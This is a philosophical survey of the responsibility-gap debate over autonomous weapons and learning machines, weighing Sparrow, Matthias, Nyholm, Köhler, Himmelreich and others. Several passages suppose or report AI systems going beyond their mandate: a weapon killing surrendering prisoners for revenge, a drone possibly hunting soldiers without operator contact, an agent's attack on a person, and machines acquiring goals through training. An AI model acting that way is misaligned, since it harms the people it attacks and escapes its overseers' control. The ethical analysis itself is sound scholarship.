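Sparrow tries to imagine punishing a robot. An army could dock its wages if it earned any, lock it up, shock it through its damage sensors, or destroy it. This might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he thinks it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moves us as human suffering does. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were grinding for lack of oil. Sparrow proposes a demanding test. If we punished a robot and then learned that another had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that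 we had seriously wronged the first robot and owed it compensation.

Sparrow thinks a robot that passed this test would be a full moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so replacing soldiers with such robots would defeat the purpose of building them. He believes machines will never pass. However, he admits that suffering may not be necessary if the aim of punishment is to rehabilitate offenders. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise argues that whether it is reasonable to punish robots depends on why we think it reasonable to punish people.

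An army could still decide to hold the officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow objects that this risks punishing officers for killings they could not control. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

### Is a target an end?

By Sparrow's definition of autonomy, the officer escapes responsibility only if the weapon acts on ends of its own. But choosing a target is normally choosing a subgoal of the mission. One of his examples is LOCAAS, a munition the US Air Force was developing to search 33 square miles for missile launchers, air defences and armoured vehicles, decide which to attack and select one of three warhead settings. It would choose which tanks to attack, but people had already decided that it should destroy tanks.

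A more recent weapon, the Kargu-2 drone, uses machine learning to classify what it sees. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) cites a UN panel's report that a Kargu-2 may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. That would show a high degree of operational independence, but not that the drone had ends of its own. Oimann observes that whoever gives the order still sets the top-level objectives, such as where and when to use the weapon, while the system has some discretion over how to achieve them. Subordinates in ordinary hierarchies also have discretion, and their commanders are still responsible for what they do.

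Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar point with a distinction from the political theorist Heather Roff. Autonomy can mean giving laws to oneself or having the power to act, including power delegated by someone else. A weapon that selects targets has delegated power. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes the same view of near-future robots and drone swarms. It argues that moral autonomy requires choosing one's own life-guiding goals, and that these machines "inherit their goals from us".

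The bombing of the surrendering soldiers looks more like a choice of ends, because nobody wanted those soldiers dead. But in another note Sparrow explains the machine's reasons so that the bombing serves aims people set. He says that the reasons in his story are an observer's interpretation, and that inside the machine there might be only a calculation that weighs the battlefield factors it was programmed to consider. He thinks an army might well program a weapon to preserve its own side's strength, attack enemy morale and gather information about new weapons. These objectives match three of the reasons in the story, because guarding prisoners uses up troops, killing them frightens the enemy, and bombing them tests the bomb. Only revenge is hard to derive from these objectives, though an observer might see it in a calculation that gives weight to friendly casualties.

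If the bombing happened that way, the programmers gave the weapon aims that killing prisoners would sometimes serve, and no effective rule against it. That looks like negligence, the one case in which Sparrow would blame them. For the programmers to be blameless, he would have to add that they took every reasonable precaution and that the machine killed the prisoners anyway, for a purpose of its own.

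Schieman points out that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so by Sparrow's strict definition no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. Yet a soldier who shoots prisoners to help his side win is responsible for shooting them. Sparrow could reply that soldiers make their country's ends their own, but a more natural explanation of the soldier's responsibility is that he understood what he was doing and could have refused.

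Commanders can also share the blame when a killer acts for ends of his own. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who slipped away from his post with three others and murdered a family. Nobody had ordered it, and it served no military aim. But Green had already told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had remained on duty. Schieman blames both Green and his chain of command.

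Sparrow can accept this, since he allows that people sometimes share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does. He could say that the commanders were responsible for leaving Green in place, and Green for the murders. If a machine had done the killing, the commanders would still bear their share of the responsibility, but nobody would bear Green's. Schieman calls Green's share "the soldier's share", though he denies that nobody would bear it. Sparrow's gap is probably best understood as this missing share. But this reading weakens his conclusion, because someone would still be partly responsible for the deaths, and he does not explain why a just war requires more than that.

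### Child soldiers and the middle region

Sparrow has argued that neither the officer nor the weapon is responsible for the weapon's actions. He uses child soldiers to show how this can happen. Children make many decisions of their own, so commanders who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not grasp the full moral significance of killing, or how a punishment relates to a crime, so they are not fit to be punished.

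Sparrow infers that there is a middle region between simple tools, whose users are responsible for them, and full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves. An agent in this region has internal states that work as ends, which makes it too independent for others to be responsible for what it does, but it is not fit to be held responsible itself. He can easily imagine machines entering this region but finds it hard to imagine them developing far enough to leave it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) summarize him as saying that military robots would be independent enough for us to deny responsibility for their actions, yet too unlike us for blame or praise to mean anything to them.

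The comparison supports only part of this. Child soldiers may be unable to answer for what they do, but other people may still be responsible for it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, as are the adult lieutenants who helped arm and manipulate them.

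Kony wanted unjust killings, so his case may be too easy. Simpson and Müller argue that the same holds when the task is permissible. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys to a car and doesn't accompany them is negligent, and the learner's near-competence is no excuse. They accept that the middle region exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. Simpson and Müller conclude that nobody was fully responsible for his death, assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But those parents had not armed the boys or sent them out to kill, whereas an officer who launches an autonomous weapon sends out something built to kill.

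Our horror at child armies may also mislead us about machines. Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal* notes that the law bans child soldiers to protect the children, and that robots need no such protection at present. It suggests that a closer comparison may be the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under enemy tanks. A dog acts independently and sometimes unpredictably, and no one can teach it the laws of war. But the comparison is of limited use to lawyers, because there is little written law on animals in combat.

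Children and machines also fall into the middle region for different reasons. Sparrow thinks machines are unfit for punishment because they cannot suffer. Child soldiers can suffer, but he excludes them because they do not understand enough. To be fit for punishment, an agent must therefore be able both to suffer and to understand enough. A machine might meet only the second requirement, since it could understand the laws of war better than its commander and still feel nothing.

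Sparrow says that child soldiers are not necessarily unpredictable, and that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. He still thinks the commander lacks control, because the child might do something else. If he is right, a lack of control can undermine responsibility even when behavior is easy to predict.

### A test with four cases

We can test whether he is right by varying where an agent's ends come from separately from how predictable the agent is. The test below is this reference's own, although most of its cases come from Sparrow and Matthias.

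| | Predictable action | Unpredictable action |
|---|---|---|
| Ends given by people | Guided missile: the officer is responsible | Stray artillery shell: the officer is responsible. Learning lift: disputed |
| Ends of its own | Reliable child assassin: the adult is responsible | Bombing of the surrendering soldiers: the officer may have an excuse |

The guided missile is the simplest case. An officer picks a building and the missile steers itself there. The missile has operational independence, but the officer is responsible because they chose the target and knew what would happen.

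People set the aims of both the stray shell and the learning lift, and nobody can predict when either will go wrong. Sparrow holds the officer responsible for the shell, while Matthias holds nobody responsible for the lift. If unpredictability alone excused people, it would excuse the officer too. Matthias could reply that gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, whereas a learning machine might fail in ways nobody had reason to expect. That reply would not cover the lift, though, because a long wait is a failure people have reason to expect.

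A weapon that selects its own targets can belong in the same category as the shell. The US Navy's Captor was a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Schieman notes that it must sometimes have made mistakes, as every such system does. He holds the sailors who laid it, and especially their commanders, responsible for its use, which includes a responsibility to place it where it would pose little risk to civilian ships.

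The child assassin example needs a small change, because in Sparrow's version an adult chooses the victim. Suppose instead that a boy hates a man for reasons of his own and will kill him if given the chance. An adult who knows this and wants the man dead gives the boy a gun and the man's address. The boy's goal is his own, but the adult is still fully to blame for the death, because the adult controlled whether the boy got the chance to act on it. So an agent's having its own goals does not excuse someone who foresees what the agent will do and arranges for it to happen.

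The bombing is the best candidate for a responsibility gap if the machine acts out of revenge, an end that nobody gave it or foresaw. The officer neither set the aim, as the artillery officer did, nor foresaw the killing, as the adult did. Even then, it matters what the officer had reason to suspect. An officer who knew that the machine could form ends of its own, and armed it anyway, would resemble the adults whom Simpson and Müller blame for giving weapons to children.

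*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues on simpler grounds that Sparrow's officer is to blame, because the officer could have chosen not to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors in pursuing its goal. This argument works for a weapon that hits the wrong target by mistake. But Sparrow's weapon commits an atrocity deliberately, and an officer who foresees errors has not necessarily foreseen that.

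The four cases differ in other ways too, since a shell is not an agent and a child is human, so it helps to change one feature of the surrender case at a time. Either of two changes makes the officer responsible again. If the officer knows that the machine takes revenge on prisoners and launches it towards some, the officer is a war criminal even though revenge is the machine's own aim. If instead the machine is pursuing the officer's aim and kills the prisoners through a kind of error that the officer knew was possible, the officer is responsible, as with artillery.

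Matthias's argument needs only unpredictability, but unpredictability leads to a gap only when people had no reason to expect that kind of harm. Simpson and Müller distinguish his gap from Sparrow's, which they call the "near-autonomy responsibility gap" and attribute to acting for reasons and choosing one's own ends. The case of the boy suggests that such choices create a gap only if they are also hard to foresee. Sparrow's argument therefore needs a weapon whose choices are hard to foresee, although he writes as if it were enough that the weapon chooses its targets. And if the machine's reasons come from programmed objectives, as his note suggests, the bombing is like the case of the stray shell, where he has conceded that the officer may be responsible.

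The table also omits goals that are neither given by people nor chosen by the machine. Training might produce a goal that no designer intended and that the machine never deliberated about.

### From responsibility to respect

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) relies much less on the responsibility argument. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why. This definition combines operational independence with unpredictability and does not mention ends. He suspects that the responsibility argument depends on a "richer and more demanding" understanding of autonomy, and says that at least some of the weapons then being designed seemed likely to have no agency.

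His new objection is that using these weapons fails to respect the people they kill. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons. When a robot decides to attack, there seems to be no person who relates to the victim in this way. But Sparrow recognises that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relation is between the officer who uses it and the victims, as when an officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there.

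He therefore appeals to convention. What counts as disrespectful treatment, of corpses for example, depends partly on what people consider disrespectful, and a survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a ban, though he admits it is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons might like. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him in the same journal, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. The objection from respect does not need a responsibility gap, because an officer can be fully responsible for an attack that shows contempt for its victims.

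Governments have not agreed on a ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that UN talks involving 128 countries ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The talks will continue until 2028.

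## Replies from 2017 to 2020: machines that serve ends set by people

Sparrow's argument for excusing the officer works only if the weapon acts on ends of its own. Between 2017 and 2020, several philosophers replied that these machines have no ends of their own, because people set the ends they pursue. These philosophers disagreed about how much agency the machines still have, and therefore about why the people behind them are responsible.

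### Robillard: a weapon is an agent or it is not

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, goes furthest. He thinks gap arguments incoherently treat a weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, a weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form. He sees no moral difference between running a decision procedure as software and having an office building full of workers carry it out.

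Robillard's blog post *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* argues that if the weapon is not an agent, the people who contributed to a harm are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, no more troubling than an unforeseeable fault in any other equipment. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, as a human would. But then it may also have rights or interests, and switching it off, reprogramming it or sending it to fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

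Robillard accepts that a weapon might do something that none of its makers intended. He attributes this to the limits on what each contributor can see, which affect any large group, rather than to the machine's autonomy. He also worries that talk of a gap excuses designers and commanders too easily. After a harm, they ought to examine what they and their colleagues did, and they have less reason to do so if they think the machine's actions had little to do with them. A commenter on the post objected that so many people stand between the programming and the firing that nobody may be able to say how to divide the blame, but that would be the problem of many hands rather than a responsibility gap.

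The charge of incoherence is too strong. Robillard counts something as an agent only if it can guide itself by moral reasons and can bear responsibility and rights. Cats fail this test, yet it is coherent to say that a cat that knocks over a vase while chasing a moth is doing something it wants to do. His claim that responsibility grows in proportion to autonomy is also doubtful, since a six-year-old makes many choices of her own but is responsible for few of them. Sparrow anticipated this kind of reply, saying that in practice people try to close his middle region by stipulating that everything in it is either a tool or a full moral agent, and that children show why this does not always convince.

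Robillard could answer that minimal agents should be grouped with tools, so when a cat or a weapon does harm, we should simply ask what the people around it knew and could have done. That may be right, but he would have to show that a minimal agent's own activity does not relieve the people behind it of responsibility. Sven Nyholm and Sebastian Köhler each tried to show this.

### Nyholm: the machine as junior partner

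Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that machines act and asks what kind of agency they have. At its simplest, agency is the pursuit of a goal in response to one's surroundings. A robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has this kind of agency. A more advanced agent also follows rules, as a footballer does when trying to score without committing a foul. Its agency is supervised if some authority, such as a referee, is watching and can stop it. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either change what it is doing or defend it.

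A self-driving car pursues the goal of reaching its destination and obeys traffic rules. People supervise it and can take over the driving or update its software. Nyholm credits it with supervised agency, but not responsible agency, because it cannot discuss its reasons with anyone. He compares it to a small child, though a child can do a much wider range of things.

Nyholm then asks who set the goal. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own. If the parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm regards the two as acting together, even if the child does nearly all the work. He thinks a self-driving car is like the child raking leaves. It does not decide to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set its goals for safety and traffic rules.

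When two agents act together, the one who does most of the work may bear none of the responsibility. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in with orders if necessary. Clearly, we should hold the adult responsible.

Nyholm applies this to two cases based loosely on crashes in 2016. In one, a traveller supervises a car on autopilot and would take over if necessary. Nyholm holds the traveller responsible. Tesla took this position after a man died when his car, on autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. It said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In the other case, the car's makers monitor how it performs and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should. Here Nyholm looks for responsibility mainly among the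 engineers. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, the company admitted that it bore some responsibility and promised to improve how its software predicts what large vehicles will do.

Cases that combine the two are harder, such as when a private owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car gets there. Nyholm does not say how to divide responsibility in these cases, but he suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who roughly understands how it works. The rights and duties of owners and makers also matter.

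Nyholm quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board for the claim that people supervise all machines "to some degree". The degree varies greatly. A traveller in a car on autopilot may be able to prevent a crash by taking the wheel, whereas engineers who update the software after a crash can prevent only the next one. In Nyholm's military example, officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it does not serve those goals. If the robot massacres prisoners, retiring it afterwards gives the officers no control over the massacre. Sparrow was writing about weapons that no one could supervise in real time. For those weapons, Nyholm's case rests almost entirely on the fact that officers set the goals.

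Nyholm concedes that responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of advanced robots that no longer collaborated with them.

### Köhler: the machine as instrument

In *Responsible AI?*, Köhler (2020) reaches similar conclusions by treating the machine as an instrument. He accepts that current machines have supervised agency but denies that this amounts to acting together with anyone.

According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, going for a walk together, unlike happening to walk beside a stranger, requires a shared intention. Each person must intend that they walk together, by way of both their intentions and plans that fit each other, and all this must be common knowledge between them. Other leading accounts add requirements, such as obligations to each other, which only a moral agent could have. A self-driving car does not meet even Bratman's conditions. The passenger may intend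 to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is only to reach the address. Neither intends that they drive home together, and the car works just as well without that intention. Putting one party in charge does not remove the need for a shared intention, because a superior and a subordinate who act together need one too.

Both philosophers hold the people responsible in Nyholm's car cases, so this disagreement does not affect who is responsible there. But the instrument view does not depend on a theory of joint action, and it can draw on familiar rules for the use of animals. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well enough for the job and warn buyers of the dangers, and the handler must protect bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine with no agency if each has a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. If he is right,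 then, contrary to Sparrow's view, minimal agency does not by itself change the user's responsibility.

Köhler distinguishes strong from weak autonomy to explain why some agents relieve us of responsibility and others do not. A strongly autonomous agent can choose its objectives, or ends, as well as the means to them. A weakly autonomous agent can adopt subgoals and choose other means, but its ends come from somebody else.

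He gives an example of each. Smith hires a mechanic, Jones, to do the annual maintenance on his car. Jones does not do it, and a malfunction goes undetected. Jones is strongly autonomous, so he is responsible, not Smith. In the other example, Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's expensive furniture and merely supervises. The dog decides how best to tear into the furniture, but it did not set itself the task, so Jackson is responsible. Köhler thinks machines are like the dog because people set their tasks.

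### The dog: harm that somebody wanted

The dog does what Jackson told it to do. He would be to blame if he had used an axe, and he is no less to blame because the dog can decide which cushion to tear first. The same goes for the adult in Nyholm's example, who set out to rob the bank. Both examples differ from the cases that led people to speak of a responsibility gap, in which nobody wanted the harm.

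Suppose instead that Jackson sends the dog to fetch a ball from his neighbour's living room, and the dog shreds the sofa cushions to reach the ball beneath them. Jackson set the aim and the dog chose the means, so the dog is still only weakly autonomous. But whether Jackson deserves blame now depends on further facts. If the dog has torn up furniture before, Jackson was careless to send it. If it has fetched balls gently for ten years, he owes his neighbour an apology and probably new cushions, but it would be harsh to blame him for the damage.

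A machine's weak autonomy therefore settles less about who is to blame than Köhler's example suggests. A person who sets an agent's aim does not escape responsibility when the agent chooses only the means. But they are not automatically to blame for everything the agent does in pursuit of that aim, because they must also meet the knowledge condition. Köhler's fuller view allows for this, since he holds users and designers responsible if they took too great a risk or too little care, and regards any remaining harm as an accident. Their blame then depends on the risk they took as well as on whose ends the machine served.

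The dog also probably has ends of its own here. Many dogs enjoy tearing up furniture, and Jackson's order may simply have let this one do what it already wanted. If so, Jackson would be no less to blame.

### The mechanic: what makes blame pass to another agent

Unlike the dog, Jones can choose his own objectives. He also understood what Smith was relying on him to do, he agreed to do it, and other people can fairly blame him for failing. Köhler holds that responsibility shifts to Jones because he can choose his objectives, but changing the example suggests that the other differences matter more.

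Suppose Smith gives the job to his seven-year-old nephew, who soon abandons the car for a game he has invented. The boy has chosen his own objective, just as Jones did. But if the brakes fail, nobody would accept Smith's excuse that he had left them to someone with ends of his own. Now suppose Jones sincerely tries to service the car but is daydreaming and forgets to check the brakes. He is still pursuing Smith's objective, and he is still to blame. So choosing one's own objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for being to blame. Blame depends instead on moral agency, which Jones has and the boy lacks.

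Köhler could reply that strong autonomy is an ability, which Jones keeps while daydreaming and a young child has only in part. But to exclude the child, Köhler would have to say that this ability includes understanding what is at stake and responding to criticism, and strong autonomy would then mean much the same as moral agency.

Jones is to blame because he is a responsible person who failed to do what he had agreed to do. Smith has an excuse because it was reasonable to rely on a trained mechanic. These facts are separate, so it is also misleading to speak of blame passing from Smith to Jones, as though there were a fixed amount of it. If Smith had known that Jones often billed customers for work he had skipped, both men would be to blame when the brakes failed, and Jones no less than before. Schieman similarly blamed both Steven Green and the commanders who had left him on duty.

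A machine with its own ends but no moral agency could not take on blame as Jones does. Whether its deployer has an excuse depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the machine, and the machine's having its own ends is, if anything, a reason not to rely on it.

If this is right, Sparrow's middle region shrinks. Some agents may still act on their own ends without being fit to be responsible, as child soldiers do, but that alone does not excuse the adults who send child soldiers out. They have an excuse only if they could not reasonably have expected what the children did, and someone who fires an ordinary gun can have the same excuse.

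### The best answer open to Sparrow

Sparrow could accept what Nyholm and Köhler say about the bank robbery and the dog, because he could deny that either agent was acting autonomously. The child with the gun was carrying out the adult's plan, and the dog was obeying Jackson.

The nephew is a harder case for him. His best answer uses the distinction from the Green case between responsibility for putting an agent in place and responsibility for what it then does. Smith is to blame for leaving his brakes to a child, and an officer may likewise be to blame for launching a weapon that nobody should trust. But if the weapon then kills prisoners for a purpose of its own, the officer was reckless but did not murder anyone. Nobody can be held responsible for the killing as a deliberate act, although it was one. The officer could tell the victims' relatives why he launched the weapon, but he did not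 share its reasons for killing the prisoners.

If the officer had every reason to trust the machine, he may not even have been reckless, and still nobody bears what Schieman calls the soldier's share. On this view, Köhler's comparison between the dog and the machine with no agency overlooks that a deliberate killing calls for somebody to answer for the decision and a malfunction does not, even though the risk to a bystander may be the same.

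The difference is real, but it may not be large enough for Sparrow's purpose. If trusted machines rarely killed for reasons of their own, he would have to explain why those deaths are worse than the accidents he tolerates. If they did so often, officers would soon have reason to expect it and would lose their excuse. Sparrow has not shown that punishing those officers for recklessness would be inadequate.

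### Hakli and Mäkelä: could a machine take the mechanic's place?

All this assumes that a machine cannot be to blame in the way Jones is. Philosophers usually defend the assumption by naming a capacity that machines lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation of machines. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) instead grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give robots every capacity that responsibility requires, including emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. They argue that the robots would still not be responsible, because of how they came to have those capacities.

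They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy depends partly on an agent's past. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

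In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele explained this with the idea of a compelled value. Roughly, a value is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not bring about that inability herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot has such values. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. In reinforcement learning, this is a reward function, a rule for scoring the results of the robot's actions. Engineers write the rule, the robot cannot discard it, and it guides everything the robot learns. Learning may make the robot unpredictable even to its designers, but it does not make the robot's values its own.

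For contrast, they describe a man who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he has a crisis, gives up nearly all his beliefs, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be even partly responsible, including when they are on a team with people.

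This argument supports Sparrow's view that machines cannot be responsible, and extends it to any machine that engineers could build. But it also rules out the machine his own argument needs, one whose autonomy relieves its deployer of responsibility. If engineers' choices lie behind everything a robot values, no robot is autonomous in his sense.

### The objection from human upbringing

People do not choose their first values either. They get them from their genes, their parents and their surroundings, and most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy, and they think engineering is closer to brainwashing than to an ordinary upbringing. But they also say that a compelled value need not come from another agent. This makes the objection harder to answer, because genes could then compel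 a value as effectively as an engineer could.

In 2019 they replied that a person can be autonomous even if outside causes determined her character, provided she acts on goals and values that are authentically her own. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that this defence misses the point, because many of their opponents already believe this. Those opponents want to know why a character that engineers designed should be any less one's own than one that came from genes and parents.

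The comparison with brainwashing does not supply the missing difference, because Beth had values of her own for the brainwashers to destroy and a new robot has none. This is important to Mele's own view. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, Mele (2025) defends a condition that excuses people when manipulators reverse, without their consent, long-standing values for which they were responsible. The condition does not require an agent to have any past at all. Mele imagines "minutelings", human clones who grow up unconscious, wake with the complete psychology of an ordinary adult, and live for no more than a minute. He takes no position on whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision it made. A new robot is much more like a minuteling than like Beth.

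Mele also imagines a designer, Diana, who assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Gudmunsen reports that Mele thinks anyone who believes responsibility is compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as responsible, because his origin does not differ significantly from anyone else's in a deterministic universe.

Hakli and Mäkelä have some support in Mele's earlier work. In 1995 he allowed that a devil might create an agent with compelled values already in place, but those values were compelled because the agent could not shed them. He also described Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them, and he saw no obstacle to her being autonomous. A robot that could revise its original objective would be like Athena. Hakli and Mäkelä give a good reason why a robot must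 start with an objective, but not why it must keep that objective. The robot may even end up aiming at something other than its reward function.

Mele's discussion of children raises another doubt about the robot's case. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. The philosopher Michael McKenna objects that a child's first values are "just dumb luck" anyway. Mele answers that Mickey had already begun, in a small way, to shape his own values by learning from the consequences of his actions. A robot that learns might also begin to shape its own values this way.

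To explain when design undermines autonomy, Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. He defines the causal source as the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable causal link to the action. When you travel home, the source is normally your own decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to. If a designer's choices settle what a robot does, those choices are the source, so the robot does not act autonomously. Gudmunsen thinks that most design is like this, but that engineers could avoid it by leaving the outcome to an evolutionary process, which is not an agent. A robot made this way could be autonomous.

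If Gudmunsen is right, a machine's choice of its own ends and its unpredictability may occur together in practice, although they are different things. A machine would be free of its designers' influence only when their choices no longer determined what it did, and by then they would probably find its behavior hard to predict.

### Which gap arguments survive

These replies defeat Sparrow's argument whenever a weapon merely selects targets within a mission that people gave it. An officer cannot use the weapon's choice of target as an excuse, any more than Jackson can use the dog's choice of cushion. The nephew case casts doubt on this excuse even when the weapon has ends of its own, unless the officer had no reason to expect what it did. At most, Sparrow's argument still applies to a deliberate atrocity by a machine that the officer reasonably trusted.

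The replies are much less effective against Matthias's argument. He never suggested that the lift had any goal except short waits, so he can agree that it serves its owner's purpose. One of Nyholm's remarks does count against him. Someone who chooses to use a device that they know to be dangerous, and that runs on a randomising program, can be responsible for the harm it does even though they can neither predict nor control it. But this user, like Sparrow's artillery officer, knows about the danger, so the example does not cover a machine that does a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect. The replies also do not address a machine that has acquired a goal nobody chose through its training.

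If the attack on Shambaugh in the MJ Rathbun affair was only a subgoal, the operator cannot escape blame by pointing to the agent's choice. But the replies do not settle whether he should have expected the attack.

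## Replies up to 2022: responsibility for taking the risk

The replies of Nyholm and Köhler leave Matthias's argument from unpredictability largely intact. Himmelreich answers it for the case of military commanders. He accepts that people are responsible only for what they control, and that a commander does not control which targets an autonomous weapon attacks. But she does control whether the weapon is deployed, and therefore whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful attack. He argues that this is enough control to make her responsible for taking that risk.

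### What a commander controls

Himmelreich defines control in terms of orders. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

Considering similar situations excludes luck. If an order led to some outcome this time but could easily have led to another, the commander did not control which one she got. The order need not mention the outcome, so she can control consequences she did not intend. Himmelreich offers the definition only as a sufficient condition, so a person who fails to meet it might still have control in some other way.

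Suppose a commander orders a weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. A reliable weapon would bomb the compound whenever she gave this order and never otherwise, so she controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out. Now suppose she orders the weapon to patrol a large region, out of contact, and attack legitimate targets. If it finds and attacks one, she does not control that attack, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led the weapon to attack something else, or nothing.

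Himmelreich calls the attack on this target a particular outcome. He contrasts it with a probabilistic outcome, which covers a range of possibilities, in this case that the weapon goes on patrol and attacks some target or none. The commander controls the probabilistic outcome, because without her order there would have been no patrol and no attack.

Himmelreich shows that the control condition need not excuse the commander, but this is a smaller result than it seems, and most of the case for holding her responsible still has to be made. "Some target or none" covers everything that could happen on a patrol, so she controls it just by controlling whether the patrol takes place. A commander who sends out an unarmed camera drone has the same kind of control. The armed patrol is a risk because of the likelihood of a wrongful attack, and the commander's awareness of that likelihood falls under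 the knowledge condition.

### Random Killing and Failed Rescue

Himmelreich supports his view with two cases. In Random Killing, a killer has two victims at his mercy and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. The killer operates the machine and one victim dies. He controlled only whether one of them would die, not which one, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. Himmelreich concludes that a person can be responsible because of their control over a probabilistic outcome.

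Unlike the killer, who wanted somebody dead, a commander may have good intentions. Himmelreich therefore adds a case called Failed Rescue. A mountain rescue commander orders her rangers to try to reach an injured climber who will otherwise die, although everyone knows that the attempt is dangerous. It fails, and the climber and a ranger die. She wanted to prevent a death, but people can still ask her to explain why she took the risk.

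Both cases differ from the patrol. The killer could be certain that somebody would die, whereas a patrol may harm nobody. A soldier trying to surrender gains nothing from the weapon overhead, unlike the climber, who had everything to gain from the rescue. The cases show that someone can be responsible for a risky decision without controlling or wanting the result, but they do not show when it is wrong to take the risk.

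### The trilemma

It may still seem that the commander is responsible for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, and not just for taking a risk. Himmelreich answers this objection by setting out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers.

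Rejecting any one of these premises blocks the gap argument. A philosopher can say that the commander does control the bombing, using a weaker notion of control such as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. A philosopher can also deny that responsibility requires control. Believers in moral luck think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others hold people responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes, or trace responsibility to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's choice to drink.

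Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses tracing to argue that even an unforeseen harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate a task to the machine, including those who designed and approved it for that task. In one of her examples, a missile that uses machine learning destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory without killing anyone on the ground, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean drinking water. The harm is attributable to the people who delegated the attack. Whether they are also to blame depends on how carefully they assessed the risk and whether their purpose justified it.

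Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for this particular bombing. He thinks it is intuitively clear that she has something to answer for, but not exactly what, and he suggests that it is her decision to take the risk. He can therefore grant his opponents both a demanding notion of control and the principle that responsibility requires such control.

However, his own definition of a responsibility gap concerns responsibility for what the machine does. If the commander is responsible only for the risk, nobody is responsible for the bombing itself, and the gap remains. His best reply is one he suggests for the killer. We can truly say that the killer is responsible for his victim's death, even though what makes this true is his control over whether one of the two would die. If we can say the same of the commander, the gap closes, but then she is responsible for the bombing after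 all, because she took the risk.

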